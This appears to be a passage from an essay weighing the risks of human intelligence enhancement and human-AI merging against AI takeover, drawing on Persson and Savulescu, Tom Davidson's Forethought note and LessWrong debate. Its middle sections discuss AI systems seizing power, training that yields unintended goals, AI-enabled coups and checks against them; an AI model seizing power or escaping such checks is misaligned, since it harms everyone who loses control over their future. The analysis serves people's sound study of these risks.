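Their first premise is that harming is easier than helping. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever have the chance to save that many at once. Damaging one part of a living body can kill it, because nearly all its parts must work together to keep it alive. At the extreme, someone might cause what Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, which makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. No one can do an equal amount of good, because no one can guarantee that worthwhile life will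 continue forever.

Science keeps putting destructive power within more people's reach, and smarter people would speed up science. TsviBT also thinks that helping is harder than harming, but he concludes from this that extra intelligence would do more for helping.

Which of them is right depends on what stops people from causing a disaster. If causing one is already easy, making people smarter adds few new attackers and may add many defenders. If it takes rare ability, such as the skill to engineer a virus, making people smarter increases the number who could do it. If everyone in a country of 100 million gained the five IQ points calculated earlier for embryo selection, the number of people above 160 would rise from about 3,200 to 12,300. If building a certain weapon required an IQ of 160, and one in 10,000 people that intelligent would use it, the expected number of attackers would rise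 from 0.3 to 1.2. The number of possible defenders would rise by the same proportion, but they would have to stop every attack.

Persson and Savulescu's remedy is moral enhancement, which means strengthening altruism and the sense of justice by biological means as well as education. The philosopher John Harris objects in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) that much of moral enhancement must consist of improving people's thinking. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, he also believes that cognitive enhancement is humanity's best defense against disaster. Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) similarly questions whether the two kinds of enhancement are separate aims. Gordon and Ragonese add in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that delaying cognitive enhancement could also delay the discovery of moral enhancement.

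Persson and Savulescu reply that they never asked for such a delay. They want both kinds of research, with some of the extra intelligence used to work out how to improve people's motives. This answers Gordon and Ragonese, but it leaves a dangerous period in which people have become more capable and nobody yet knows how to make them kinder.

That period could be long. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, say the science of moral enhancement is still at an early stage. One candidate, the hormone oxytocin, increases trust and sympathy, but perhaps only toward people in one's own group, so a ruler might find it very useful. In experiments, people who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice one person to save a group if that person was of another race.

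Persson and Savulescu accept that morally imperfect people would have to administer moral enhancement and might misuse it. They still think the risk is worth taking, and they do not rule out enhancing people, especially children, without their consent. But a government with that authority would have much of the power Rafferty fears, because it could decide that loyalty to the government was part of being good.

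### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

A world takeover by a merged person might be no better than one by an AI. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson leans toward thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

He first compares ordinary humans with ordinary AI systems. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life sometimes still does. Developers try to reward AI only for being helpful, honest and kind, and they can monitor an AI much more closely than anyone can monitor a child. He therefore expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average person does.

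An AI that took over the world would probably be one whose training had gone wrong, not an average one. Suppose researchers could score the values of humans and AIs, with higher scores for better values. Humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, AIs average 70 with a standard deviation of 30, and only those scoring below 40 would seize power. The humans who seized power would average about 35, and the AIs about 24. The AIs that seized power would have worse values than the humans who did, even though AIs have better values on average, because AI values vary more.

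Davidson doubts that a takeover would reveal so much about an AI's values. Willingness to seize power may depend mostly on whether an agent respects laws and accepts correction. Developers might fail to teach an AI these traits but still make it care about people. If these traits were unrelated to caring about people, the AIs that seized power in the example would still average 70.

Davidson expects humans who seize power to be more self-obsessed and ruthless than average. Some might be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. A secure ruler would have less reason to hurt people for advantage, but security would not restrain a ruler who enjoyed hurting them.

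Readers on the forum LessWrong raised two main objections to Davidson's essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One was that developers were increasingly training AI by rewarding success at automated tasks, which could produce goals that nobody intended. Davidson accepts in the essay that such training might favor productivity over kindness, and that an AI trained this way might waste much of the future.

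The other objection was that an AI would be much more likely than augmented people to cause human extinction, since almost no competent person wants that. A skeptic answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler, the skeptic argued, needed other people's cooperation, so he had to keep some of them alive and fairly content, but he might have killed nearly everyone if he'd had machines to replace them. A defender of the objection replied that most of what people want, apart from physical comfort, involves other people. Even a tyrant who wants everyone to cower needs other people alive. The skeptic thought that AI companions might eventually satisfy these social desires too.

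The best reason to prefer a human ruler to an AI is that the AI might cause human extinction. People who survive under a tyrant may someday be free, as one reader pointed out. This advantage would shrink if the tyrant could control everyone's thoughts, and it would not make up for a ruler who wanted to torture people indefinitely.

Merging could combine the bad features of both kinds of ruler. Davidson expects an AI to avoid some disastrous mistakes that a human might make, but he notes that a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too. A merged ruler might therefore have a human's desire for revenge and an AI's competence. If value drift removed the ruler's interest in other people, it would also remove the main reason to expect a human ruler to keep them alive.

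### Death, allies, law and rivals

Even the most powerful people have faced limits that an AI might not. They die, they depend on others, the law can punish them, and rivals can oppose them. Each form of augmentation weakens different limits.

| Limit | Higher intelligence without AI | An attached AI | Uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Mostly unchanged | The AI can pursue the ruler's goals after the ruler dies | The ruler can keep running, with backups |
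| Need for allies | Still strong | Weaker as AI and robots replace people | Copies can replace allies |
| Law | Police can still arrest the person | An arrest may not stop the AI | Police must find every copy |
| Rivals | Have decades to catch up | Depend on who else gets access | Depend on who else has computers |

Death has ended many dictatorships, or at least given people a chance to change them. Uploading is the clearest threat to this limit, but a regime could also outlast its ruler. Forethought warns that coup leaders could use AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. Greater intelligence would not extend a dictator's life unless the dictator's scientists found a way to slow aging.

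Dependence on others may be the most important of these limits, but the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could weaken it. A strike by truck drivers can paralyze a country today, but it would achieve little if the trucks drove themselves. The public might therefore lose its best means of resistance long before a merged person tried to seize power.

Unlike AI, augmented people have bodies that police can put in prison, which gives the law one advantage over them. Persson and Savulescu note that pilots, doctors and chefs have power over hundreds of lives, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing it. But those measures depend on inspectors being able to understand what a pilot or doctor has done, so they would be less useful against someone whose plans no inspector could follow.

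Wide access to augmentation would help against a single would-be ruler, which was the point of Musk's comparison with a planet full of Supermen. But Persson and Savulescu point out that when many people have destructive power, it takes very few malevolent or deranged ones to endanger everyone. If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of using it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

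If *p* is one in a million, the chance is about 0.1 percent with 1,000 people, 63 percent with a million, and almost 100 percent with 10 million.

Forethought recommends something between these extremes. To prevent a monopoly, AI companies would share their most powerful systems with several independent institutions, but not with everyone. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. Courts, legislatures and auditors could check one another, as they do now. With only 100 people in control, random misuse would be very unlikely. But people who compete for such positions may be more ruthless than average, and they might conspire.

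Forethought also wants AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. That safeguard could let more people safely have powerful AI, but it would be awkward for anyone who hoped to merge with one. The AI would sometimes have to refuse the person it was joined to, and perhaps report what that person was planning. Someone else would also have to decide what the AI must refuse, which would give them some power over every merged person.
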